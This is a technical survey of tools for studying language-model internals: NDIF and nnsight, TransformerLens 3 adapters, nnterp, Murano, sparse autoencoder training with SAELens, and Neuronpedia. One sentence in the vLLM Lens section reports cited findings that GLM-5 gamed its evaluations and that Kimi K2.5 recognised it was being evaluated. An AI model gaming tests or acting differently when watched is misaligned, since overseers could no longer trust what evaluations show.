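To compare NDIF and Petals fairly, the developers ran private copies of both on a server with one GPU and a network connection of about 60 MB per second. The two performed similarly when they only ran the model. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the changes and calculated the logit difference on the server. At that network speed, sending the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B for 1,000 tokens takes about half a second each way for one layer. The result is convincing evidence for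 running this kind of code on the server. It is less informative about Petals in normal use, where many computers share the work, and Petals is designed mainly for ordinary inference.

### Models and access in 2026

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois hosts NDIF's hardware. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for NDIF. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. It marked the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm".

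"Warm" presumably means that NDIF loads the model when someone asks for it. The eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter or DeepSeek R1 at one byte, but not both at once. A researcher who wants one of the largest models may therefore have to wait for it to load.

Users have also wanted a wider choice of models. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited testers for "hot-swapping", a step towards letting users deploy any Hugging Face model on the service. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* described deploying models on demand, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Its examples included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell.

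Access requires a free key. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all its hosted models as open for public use, but *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. Others can still use nnsight on their own hardware. NDIF advises users to develop an experiment locally on a small model, where mistakes are easier to find, and then run the same code on a large one. Its web application, Workbench, lets users run experiments without writing code.

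NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that use nnsight or the service. nnsight also runs locally, so this figure doesn't show how many of the papers studied a model that the researchers couldn't have loaded themselves.

Neither tool gives access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The developers argue that a company could offer the same kind of service without publishing its weights. To keep the weights secret, though, the company would have to stop users from saving many of the measurements that make nnsight useful. For example, someone who can read both the input and the output of a linear layer with 4,096 inputs needs only about 4,100 suitably varied tokens to solve for its weights, apart from rounding errors.

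### Connecting to fast inference engines

Companies and researchers often use vLLM, an open-source engine that handles many requests at once, to run models quickly. In the paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues classed vLLM among the systems that return only a model's output and don't let users inspect or change its internals. nnsight has since gained a wrapper for vLLM. In NDIF's example, the user loads the model with `VLLM` instead of `LanguageModel` and reads the logits at each generation step inside a tracing context. The `tensor_parallel_size` setting controls how many GPUs share the model.

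*vLLM Lens*, a post from 2026, introduces a library that other programmers built for studying internal activations while a model generates text in vLLM. Researchers had commonly generated the text with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's slower code to examine it. The library's developers found that other tools were too slow, or didn't support the largest models or models spread over several machines. They cite work that found that GLM-5, with 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, was aware of being evaluated, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are both larger than any model on NDIF's June list, and newer than the Llama 3.1 models of 2024 and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025.

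## Supporting many architectures by reimplementing or wrapping models

nnsight and vLLM Lens both run model code that other people wrote. The first two versions of TransformerLens instead contain their own transformer. The developers of any tool that reads activations have to choose between reimplementing the model and wrapping the existing code. Their choice affects which models a researcher can study and how closely the results match the original model.

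A reimplementation can have a hook point at every intermediate value and the same names for every model. But somebody has to code each new architecture, and the new code may behave differently from the original. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, adds that it can't use optimisations written for a particular architecture. A wrapper keeps the original's exact behaviour and works as soon as the original does, but it inherits the original's names and any changes its developers make. For example, these are the names for the output of layer 5:

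| Interface | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, or nnsight without renaming | `transformer.h[5]` | `model.layers[5]` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | `layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

Reimplemented models sometimes behave differently from the originals. In the notes for version 2.9.0 in TransformerLens' *Releases*, the developers wrote that several models now behaved "closer to how they behave in Transformers", Hugging Face's library. They also fixed a bug that made the Bloom models produce strange outputs when the library reused earlier keys and values. The notes don't give the size of the errors, so researchers who used an earlier version would have to rerun their experiments to find out whether the results change.

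### Loading and patching times

*NNsight and NDIF* also compares four libraries, including David Bau's baukit, using the same machine and IOI prompts as its timing test of remote execution. All times are in seconds.

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
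| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens, the only reimplementation, took about three times as long as the others to load each model. The nnsight developers attribute this to converting the weights to a standard format. Gemma-7B took an extra 15 seconds to load, about as long as 70 patching runs, so the delay matters most to someone who reloads the model often.

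Patching times were similar for the two larger models, with TransformerLens slightly faster than the others on both. On GPT2-XL, it took almost three times as long as the others. The developers mention only loading as an exception and don't explain the GPT2-XL result. They concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library by its features and ease of use, which is reasonable given these figures. The test predates TransformerLens 3, which no longer converts the weights by default, so the newer version's loading times could be quite different.

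### Common names with nnterp

Clément Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top of nnsight. It keeps the Hugging Face code and gives the modules common names, close to those of Llama. For GPT-2, it renames `h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `ln_f` to `ln_final`. The original names still work. The code below adds the output of layer 3 to the output of layer 10:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

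model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    early = model.layers_output[3]
    model.layers_output[10] = model.layers_output[10] + early
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

To run this on Llama, the user changes only the model's name. The user must still read from the layers in order, as in current versions of nnsight.

The common names cover fewer values than the hook points in TransformerLens. They include the inputs and outputs of layers, attention modules and MLPs, but not queries, keys, values or individual MLP neurons. For most models, users can also turn on access to attention patterns, which requires "eager" attention, a slower implementation that computes the whole pattern as a separate step. nnterp reads the pattern from inside the attention code with nnsight's `.source` feature, so this access can break if Hugging Face's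 developers rename a variable. When Dumas published the paper, attention patterns did not yet work for four of the 26 model classes it lists, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

nnterp runs four kinds of test whenever a user loads a model:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Attention probabilities sum to one.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping a layer preserves causality, which presumably means that the skip affects only later computation.

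Dumas calls these tests sanity checks, not guarantees. For example, attention patterns from the wrong layer would also sum to one. The tests are still useful because they run automatically. On nnterp's package page, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, he also asks users who find a bug to reproduce it in plain nnsight, which helps show which library caused it.

### When a tuple became a tensor

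In 2025, the load-time tests caught a change in the layer outputs of Hugging Face's library on the day it appeared. Before version 4.54, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. From that version on, it returned the residual stream directly. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't say how many or which results they affected.

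Suppose a researcher wants to zero the residual stream at the last position after one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and writes:

```python
output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

With the old format, the code zeroes all 4,096 numbers at the last position of each prompt. With the new format, `output[0]` is a two-dimensional tensor for the first prompt, with one vector per position, so the code zeroes the last number in each vector. For one ten-token prompt, it changes 10 numbers instead of 4,096, and the researcher may conclude that the last position hardly matters. nnterp's `layers_output` returns the full tensor whichever format the model uses.

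Users could easily have missed the change in the release notes. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes, none of which concerns the output of Llama or Qwen layers. The change probably came from a clean-up of the code for returning hidden states and attention patterns, which the notes describe separately. The developers wrote that they had kept the functionality, which may have been true for people who used the models in the ordinary way. But interpretability researchers depend on internal details that the developers of a model library have little reason to keep stable.

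### Adapters in TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, moved away from the library's original design, in which models shared a single transformer implementation. Larson called this a "beautiful design in theory", but adding models to it was the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2, and support fell behind the models that people wanted to study. The new class, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds hook points through an architecture adapter, which specifies where each standard component is in that model.

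For some models, the adapter also has to split a layer's output. Hugging Face's GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in a single linear layer with 2,304 outputs. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* explains that the bridge provides separate hook points for the three. Each has 768 numbers per position, arranged as 12 heads of 64, so users can still edit one head's queries.

Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 launched with adapters for 48 architectures, which by Larson's count cover 9,000 models. They cover so many because each adapter works for every model with the same architecture, including the many fine-tuned copies on Hugging Face. During the beta, Bryce Meyer described support for almost 5,000 models as "hypothetical". The documentation now marks which models the developers have tested end to end.

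Most existing code needs few changes because `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before and the old hook-point names remain as aliases. `HookedTransformer` still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

The bridge and nnterp both use common names for the parts of unmodified Hugging Face models, but this similarity doesn't show that the bridge was based on nnterp. Larson credits Meyer with much of the design and doesn't mention nnterp in the announcement.

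### An old analysis without compatibility mode

The change most likely to affect results is that the bridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them. To get the weight processing that earlier versions applied by default, the user has to switch on compatibility mode:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
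model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

TransformerLens's migration guide lists direct logit attribution among the analyses that need the last line. The old formula for each component's share of the logit difference relies on processed weights, which already include the final layer normalisation's scale γ.

A made-up model with a residual stream of four numbers shows the effect. Two components write c₁ = (2, −2, 0, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0, 2, −2). Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2. The unembedding vector for the correct name minus the one for the wrong name is d = (2, 0, 1, 0), the scale is γ = (1, 1, 4, 1), and there are no biases.

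| | Share of c₁ | Share of c₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula, compatibility mode on | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Old formula, compatibility mode off | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The model's actual logit difference is 6. Without compatibility mode, the old code computes shares that add up to only half of that and ranks the wrong component first. The code still runs normally and the model's predictions don't change, so the mismatch in the total is the only warning. Nanda's notebook printed both numbers, and a researcher who kept that check would notice the mistake.

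Weight processing should not change the logit difference when a researcher patches a whole activation from one run into another, provided both runs use the same weights. But it can change the result of setting a head's values to zero, because it moves a constant out of the head.

For mixture-of-experts models, TransformerLens' developers recommend leaving compatibility mode off. In these models, a router chooses a few small networks, called experts, to process each token. If the last expert chosen has a score of 0.5012 and the next one 0.5009, a rounding error of 0.0004 can swap them. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives the standard deviation of the absolute logit error for Mixtral in half precision as about 0.002. That is small beside the IOI logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't exclude a few much larger errors. The developers also recommend using higher precision,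 which suits researchers who need processed weights for direct logit attribution.

### What can still go wrong in an adapter

Wrapping still leaves some reimplemented code. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* explains that the bridge uses eager attention because its hooks need the attention patterns. For component tests on one model, Apertus, the developers also switch the Hugging Face copy to eager attention so that it matches the bridge. Some adapters contain temporary patches for faults in Hugging Face's code.

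*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records a recent bug of this kind in TransformerLens. The bridge's own version of the attention calculation used by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7-Flash read a setting for how the model encodes positions but never applied it. In component tests, some values were off by about 0.005. The developers found the error when they added GLM-4.7-Flash and compared its attention module with the original.

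They tested that adapter on a tiny model with random weights, and its final output matched Hugging Face's exactly. They listed the full model, which has more than 30 billion parameters, as still needing a test on larger hardware. A test on a tiny model can show that the adapter connects the right modules, but not that the full model fits in memory or behaves well at low precision.

The standard test suite is also written for transformers. Mamba models use a different mechanism instead of ordinary attention layers, so TransformerLens has 81 separate tests for its Mamba adapters.

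Comparing several tools can reveal errors that a tool's own tests miss. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, the software that now runs Neuronpedia. It uses vLLM and provides 34 standard hook points. Lin compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability engines. He found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped to fix them. He doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were, but he published the comparison scripts, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

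### Maintainers and money

In 2025, Meyer applied for money to build the bridge through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for his mentee, Fabian. The full goal of $30,000 would have let him maintain TransformerLens for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit, though he would gain no money from it. One supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens.

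Meyer later reported that the beta covered 90% of uses and that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. He then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson, a software engineer, had worked with Meyer on earlier projects and had contributed to TransformerLens since autumn 2025. Larson doesn't say why Meyer stepped back, and it is unclear whether funding was the reason.

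At the April release, the bridge could not yet spread a model over several GPUs with the library's old settings. By September, the developers had added multi-GPU loading and many new adapters, including one for MiniMax-M2, though some of these changes may not have reached a numbered release. Larson had announced a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters, and the records of many new adapters name Claude as a co-author. Drafting adapters this way could close the gap in model support, but it makes careful comparison with the original models more important.

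### Shared addresses in Murano

Even when each library uses common names internally, a researcher who uses several libraries has to translate between them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework in which loading, recording, attribution, intervention and evaluation are steps in a pipeline. The idea of composable steps comes from the machine-learning libraries Keras and scikit-learn. Murano accesses models through nnterp, which uses nnsight, so a change in Hugging Face's code can still affect a Murano experiment.

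The steps identify parts of a model by a shared address, called a Node. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` has these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L5` | Layer 5 |
| `self_attn` | Attention module |
| `h3` | Head 3 |
| `Q` | Query |
| `p-1` | Last token position |

An attribution step can store the addresses of the most important heads, and an ablation step can read them without conversion. But only path patching accepts the part of an address that specifies queries, keys or values, and other operations that target components reject it. A valid address can also point to the wrong token. For example, if the user pads the end of a short prompt to match a longer one, its last position holds padding instead of a word.

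Before each step, the pipeline checks that the required inputs exist and have the declared type. This catches steps in the wrong order, but not incorrect numbers. To check the numbers, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of published studies, starting with the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. They replaced each attention head's output at the last word with its output from a corrupted prompt and measured the change in the logit difference.

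| Finding by Wang and colleagues | Result in Murano |
|---|---|
| Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 support the correct name | The three largest falls when patched |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose it | The two largest rises when patched |
| S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries | Confirmed for 9.9 and 10.0; opposite direction for 9.6 |
| They do not act through the name movers' values | No measurable change |
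| Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5% | Rises by 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520 |

The ranking identifies the same heads as the original study. Patching the name movers' queries through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for head 9.9 and 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore say they only partly reproduced this finding.

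They also conclude that the result in the last row, where they replaced the heads' outputs with averages, does not show that the name movers are necessary. They are right, but the result isn't evidence of a fault in Murano either. Wang and colleagues had already found that backup heads compensate when the name movers are missing. The small difference between a 5% fall and a 1% rise could come from the prompts or from the averages used as replacements.

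The other reproduction, on LLaMA-2-13B, repeated a study in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the residual stream that separate true statements from false ones. Adding such a direction to false statements covered 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE", compared with 0.85 in the original. Subtracting it from true statements covered 0.98, compared with 0.97. These main results were close to the original, but the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

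The IOI sweep took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in plain nnsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure usability. Shorter code also leaves more of the experiment inside the library, where the user is less likely to see it. In this sweep, for example, Murano held the other heads' outputs fixed but let the MLPs change, so some of each head's measured effect may have passed through the MLPs.

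### Checking a loaded model

A few short tests can catch most of these errors before an experiment starts:

1. **Compare the output with the original model.** Use the same tokens, including any start marker, and 32-bit precision. On the bridge, do this before switching on compatibility mode. Afterwards, compare log probabilities, because weight processing shifts the logits.

```python
import torch
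from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
tokens = model.to_tokens("The capital of Italy is")

with torch.no_grad():
    gap = (model(tokens) - original(tokens).logits).abs().max()
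print(gap)                                       # should be close to zero
```

2. **Check the internal values.** Attention patterns should sum to one. In GPT-2, the residual stream before a layer plus the attention and MLP outputs should equal the stream after it. Test the stream between attention and MLP as well. TransformerLens' page on the bridge's structure gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which used to hold different values, so at least one entry is wrong or misleading.
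3. **Make edits with known results.** Writing an activation back unchanged should leave the output as it was. If two prompts differ in one token, patching the residual stream at that position before layer 0 should fully reproduce the other prompt's output.
4. **Edit two prompts of equal length in one batch, then separately.** The results should agree apart from rounding. This test exposes code that edits only the first prompt after a change from tuples to tensors.
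5. **Reproduce a published number.** For GPT-2 small, the clean and corrupted prompts in Nanda's patching experiment should give logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738. An exact figure for a fixed prompt is a stricter test than a ranking of heads.
6. **Record the set-up.** Save the versions of the interpretability library and of Hugging Face's library, the model's revision, the precision, the attention implementation and the weight-processing settings. Repeat the tests after upgrading any of the software.

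## Training sparse autoencoders and sharing their features

Researchers who can read a model's activations still have to work out what they represent. Single neurons are a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things. Channel 55 of mixed4e, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars. Since 2023, many researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a larger set of directions from the activations. They also share their trained SAEs, and public websites show what each learned feature responds to.

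### From neurons to learned features

Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis, which some researchers contest, is that a model stores many concepts as directions in its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that the model has so many of these directions that they can't all be perpendicular.

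Suppose a model stores three features, A, B and C, in two units, along the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A researcher reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
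| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The first unit changes with all three features, so no single label fits it. Reading along the three directions separates the features perfectly when only one is active. When A and B occur together, each reading is half the feature's true strength. The approach therefore depends on sparsity, with few features active at once.

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this idea to decades of research on sparse coding, and Jørgensen and Hansen credit SAEs to 2011 lecture notes by Andrew Ng and others.

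### Equations, loss and size

For an activation x, an SAE computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes an activation z_i for each feature. The function f, such as ReLU, sets most of these to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the model's activation as a sum of feature directions (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its z_i. Transcoders use the same two equations to approximate an MLP.

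Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S(z) is a penalty for active features. If λ is too small, the SAE can use thousands of features for every token. If λ is too large, the SAE leaves out information that the model needs.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token. An SAE with 32 times as many features has 24,576, and its encoder and decoder each have 768 × 24,576 weights, for a total of about 37.7 million. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so SAEs of this size for all 12 layers would have more than three times as many weights as the model.

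In the classic SAE, S(z) is the sum of the feature activations, known as an L1 penalty. This penalty makes the learned activations too low. If a feature's direction has length one and its true activation is a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the learned activation. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 3 and λ = 1, the SAE learns 2.5. Later types control sparsity in other ways. The last column gives the assessment in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to SAELens, which is the most widely integrated training library.

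| Type | How it limits active features | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | L1 penalty | Legacy, but easy to train |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly | Legacy |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations for each token | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of k per token across a batch | State of the art and easy to train |
| JumpReLU | Sets activations below a learned threshold to zero | State of the art, but harder to train |
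| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As BatchTopK, with smaller SAEs nested inside the full one | State of the art, but slower, with more settings |

With BatchTopK, a token's active features depend on the other tokens in the batch. SAELens saves a trained BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE so that a token gets the same result in any batch.

### Training one with SAELens

The code below trains the GPT-2 SAE described above.

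```python
from sae_lens import (
    BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig, LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig,
    LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner, LoggingConfig)

config = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gpt2-small",
    hook_name="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",       # where to read
    model_from_pretrained_kwargs={"center_writing_weights": False},
    dataset_path="monology/pile-uncopyrighted",
    streaming=True,
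    context_size=256,
    n_batches_in_buffer=64,                    # store and shuffle
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    training_tokens=30_000 * 4096,
    lr=5e-5,
    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(d_in=768, d_sae=32 * 768, k=50),
    logger=LoggingConfig(log_to_wandb=True, wandb_project="gpt2_sae"),
    device="cuda")

sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(config).run()
sae.save_inference_model("gpt2_layer_8")
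```

The library then works through these steps:

1. **Collect activations.** It runs GPT-2 on text and reads the residual stream before layer 8. GPT-2's weights don't change.
2. **Store and shuffle them.** Neighbouring tokens come from the same text and have similar activations, so SAELens mixes activations from many prompts in a buffer.
3. **Train the SAE.** Each of the 30,000 steps uses 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens in all.
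4. **Log the results.** The log includes the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the number of dead ones, which never or almost never activate.

SAELens can also save all the activations to disk before training, which lets a researcher try several settings without running the language model again. For this example, the file would take 123 million × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 377 GB. The library's developers write that one A100 GPU can usually train a decent SAE for a real language model in hours.

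The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, where x̄ is the average activation:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

This is best read alongside L0, the average number of active features per token, because an SAE can easily improve its reconstruction by using more features. Researchers also replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. They often express this relative to the effect of setting x to zero, which can make the SAE look better than it is. Suppose the model's loss is 3.2 normally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The SAE recovers 98% of the loss, but an increase of 0.2 may still be as large as the gap in loss between the model and a much smaller one.

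Even when the figures are good, the researcher still has to check whether the features mean anything by reading the texts that activate them and testing what happens when the features change.

### How training and loading go wrong

A feature is dead if it is inactive for every input. Standard SAEs are prone to dead features because ReLU passes no gradient to a feature while it is off, so the feature may never recover. The problem appears in the training log as a rising count of dead features. If 40% of 24,576 features die, the researcher has spent compute on all of them but has fewer than 15,000 to study. An older version of SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends raising the L1 penalty slowly at the start of training to avoid dead features.

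Attaching an SAE to the wrong hook point causes an error only if the activations there have the wrong size. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 has 3,072 neuron activations per token, so passing them to an SAE with 768 inputs raises an error in PyTorch. But the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all have 768 values per token in every layer, so an SAE trained on one of them will run on any other and return features, usually with a poor reconstruction and an L0 far from its training value.

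Mismatched weight processing is harder to notice. For example, TransformerLens' older default centres the residual stream. Suppose the stream's mean is 0.2 and a feature's encoder weights add up to 5. Centring lowers the feature's input by 1, so an input of 1.5 becomes 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, the feature switches off, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Explained variance is again the best way to detect the problem. SAELens' guide advises leaving centring off during training, as the code above does. Anyone who uses the SAE later has to load the model in the same way.

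Some failures don't show up in measures of reconstruction or sparsity. Barez and colleagues list duplicate features, absorption and instability between training runs. In absorption, a general feature stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature covers them instead. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may stay off for "snake" because the SAE can store that spelling in its snake feature and use one fewer active feature. A researcher who reads only the texts where the general feature is active won't see the missing cases. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random starts had different features. This instability makes it hard to treat any one SAE's features as a complete list of what the model represents.

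### SAELens and two other libraries

According to its older guide, SAELens at first accepted only models from TransformerLens. Users had to specify the hook point's name and the layer number separately, and the guide included a warning that the two must match. The SAELens code that collected activations declared its model as a `HookedRootModule`, TransformerLens' base class.

The training setup in the current guide also accepts Hugging Face models, and its settings no longer repeat the layer number. In version 6, a trained SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it can process activations of the right size from plain hooks, nnsight or any other source. SAELens is still most closely integrated with TransformerLens, through the `HookedSAETransformer` class, and its training examples use TransformerLens hook names.

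Samuel Marks and colleagues wrote dictionary_learning, which reads activations with nnsight. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a smaller library that works directly on Hugging Face models.

| | SAELens | dictionary_learning | EleutherAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | TransformerLens or Hugging Face | nnsight | Hugging Face |
| Activations | Buffer in memory, with an option to save to disk | Buffer in memory | Computed during training, never saved |
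| SAE types | Seven | Several | Mainly TopK |

EleutherAI's approach needs no storage, which matters for a large model, but a researcher who tries ten settings one after another has to run the language model each time. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager adapted dictionary_learning's training algorithms for *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs.

An SAE library can also be one part of a larger experiment. Murano, for instance, loads SAEs with SAELens. In one example, Bayat Makou and colleagues encoded six sentences that mention California, ranked the features most active on that word, and added one feature's direction to Gemma 2 2B's residual stream while the model generated text.

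### Public pages for neurons and features

An SAE with 24,576 features is too large for one person to read, so researchers publish pages that others can search. OpenAI Microscope, launched in 2020, was an early site of this kind and showed feature visualisations for the units of well-known image models. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope covered language models, and each page listed the passages of real text that most activated one neuron.

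Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) writes that the site used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and data from Neuroscope. He doesn't mention Microscope, whose connection to the later sites is inferred from their resemblance.

At first Neuronpedia was partly a game, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. It collected more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game on Joseph Bloom's advice and concentrated on tools for researchers. Neuronpedia and SAELens now both belong to Decode Research.

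A feature page on Neuronpedia contains the following:

| Part of the page | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Top activations | Texts in which the feature is most active, token by token |
| Top logits | Output tokens that the feature's direction raises most |
| Activation density | How often the feature is active |
| Explanation | A short label, usually written by a language model |
| Live test | The feature's activation on text that the visitor types |

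A feature's top logits come from multiplying its decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives the feature's direct effect on each output token's logit. Like direct logit attribution, this leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

### Automatic labels and their scores

A language model labels a feature by reading a sample of the feature's strongest activations. One of Neuronpedia's methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the model 24 tokens around each peak, the token at the peak and the top ten logits. It is an attempt to replicate the method Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the labels are shorter than before and better at describing features that prepare the model's next word. For example, a feature that makes the model say "Paris" may be active on "the capital of France is", so the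 text alone would suggest a feature for France or capitals.

OpenAI's 2023 method, which Neuronpedia built on, also scores labels. A second language model uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 2, the correlation is 0.98.

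A poor label can still get a high score. If the scored texts all contain strong activations, the label hasn't been tested on weak ones, which may have a different meaning. The score also measures only how well the label describes when the feature is active, and a label that does this well may not predict how the feature affects the output.

### Search, steering and graphs

Visitors can search Neuronpedia by the meaning of a label, or enter a text and find the features that respond most to it. They can also steer a model by changing a feature while it writes. One way is to add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Another, which Jørgensen and Hansen take from Anthropic's work, sets the feature to a fixed value α. They first compute the error e = x − x̂, then decode the altered features and add e back, so that the edit doesn't also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.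 With d_f for the feature's direction, the result simplifies to

new activation = x + (α − z_f) · d_f

If the feature's activation is 3 and α is 100, the edit adds 97 times the direction.

The site also hosts the attribution graphs that circuit-tracer produces. Decode Research built this part with the Anthropic Fellows who wrote circuit-tracer. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced that visitors could change features from within a graph and trace Qwen3 4B. A later version of circuit-tracer, to which nnsight's Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman contributed, let Neuronpedia produce graphs for Gemma 3.

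The site covered 11 models when Lin published its code in March 2025. By autumn 2026 it listed 40, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had more than five terabytes of data. It now offers other methods alongside SAE features, such as probes and tools that translate activations into sentences. Larger models also required faster software, and Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

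### Released sets such as Gemma Scope

Researchers can use a released SAE instead of training one. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the layers of Gemma 2 models, and many of their features have labels on Neuronpedia. The code below loads one of these SAEs and checks it on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
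    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", device="cuda")

features = sae.encode(activations)       # shape: batch, position, 2304
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
centre = activations.mean(dim=(0, 1))
explained = 1 - ((activations - rebuilt) ** 2).sum() / (
    (activations - centre) ** 2).sum()
active = (features > 0).sum(-1).float().mean()      # L0
```

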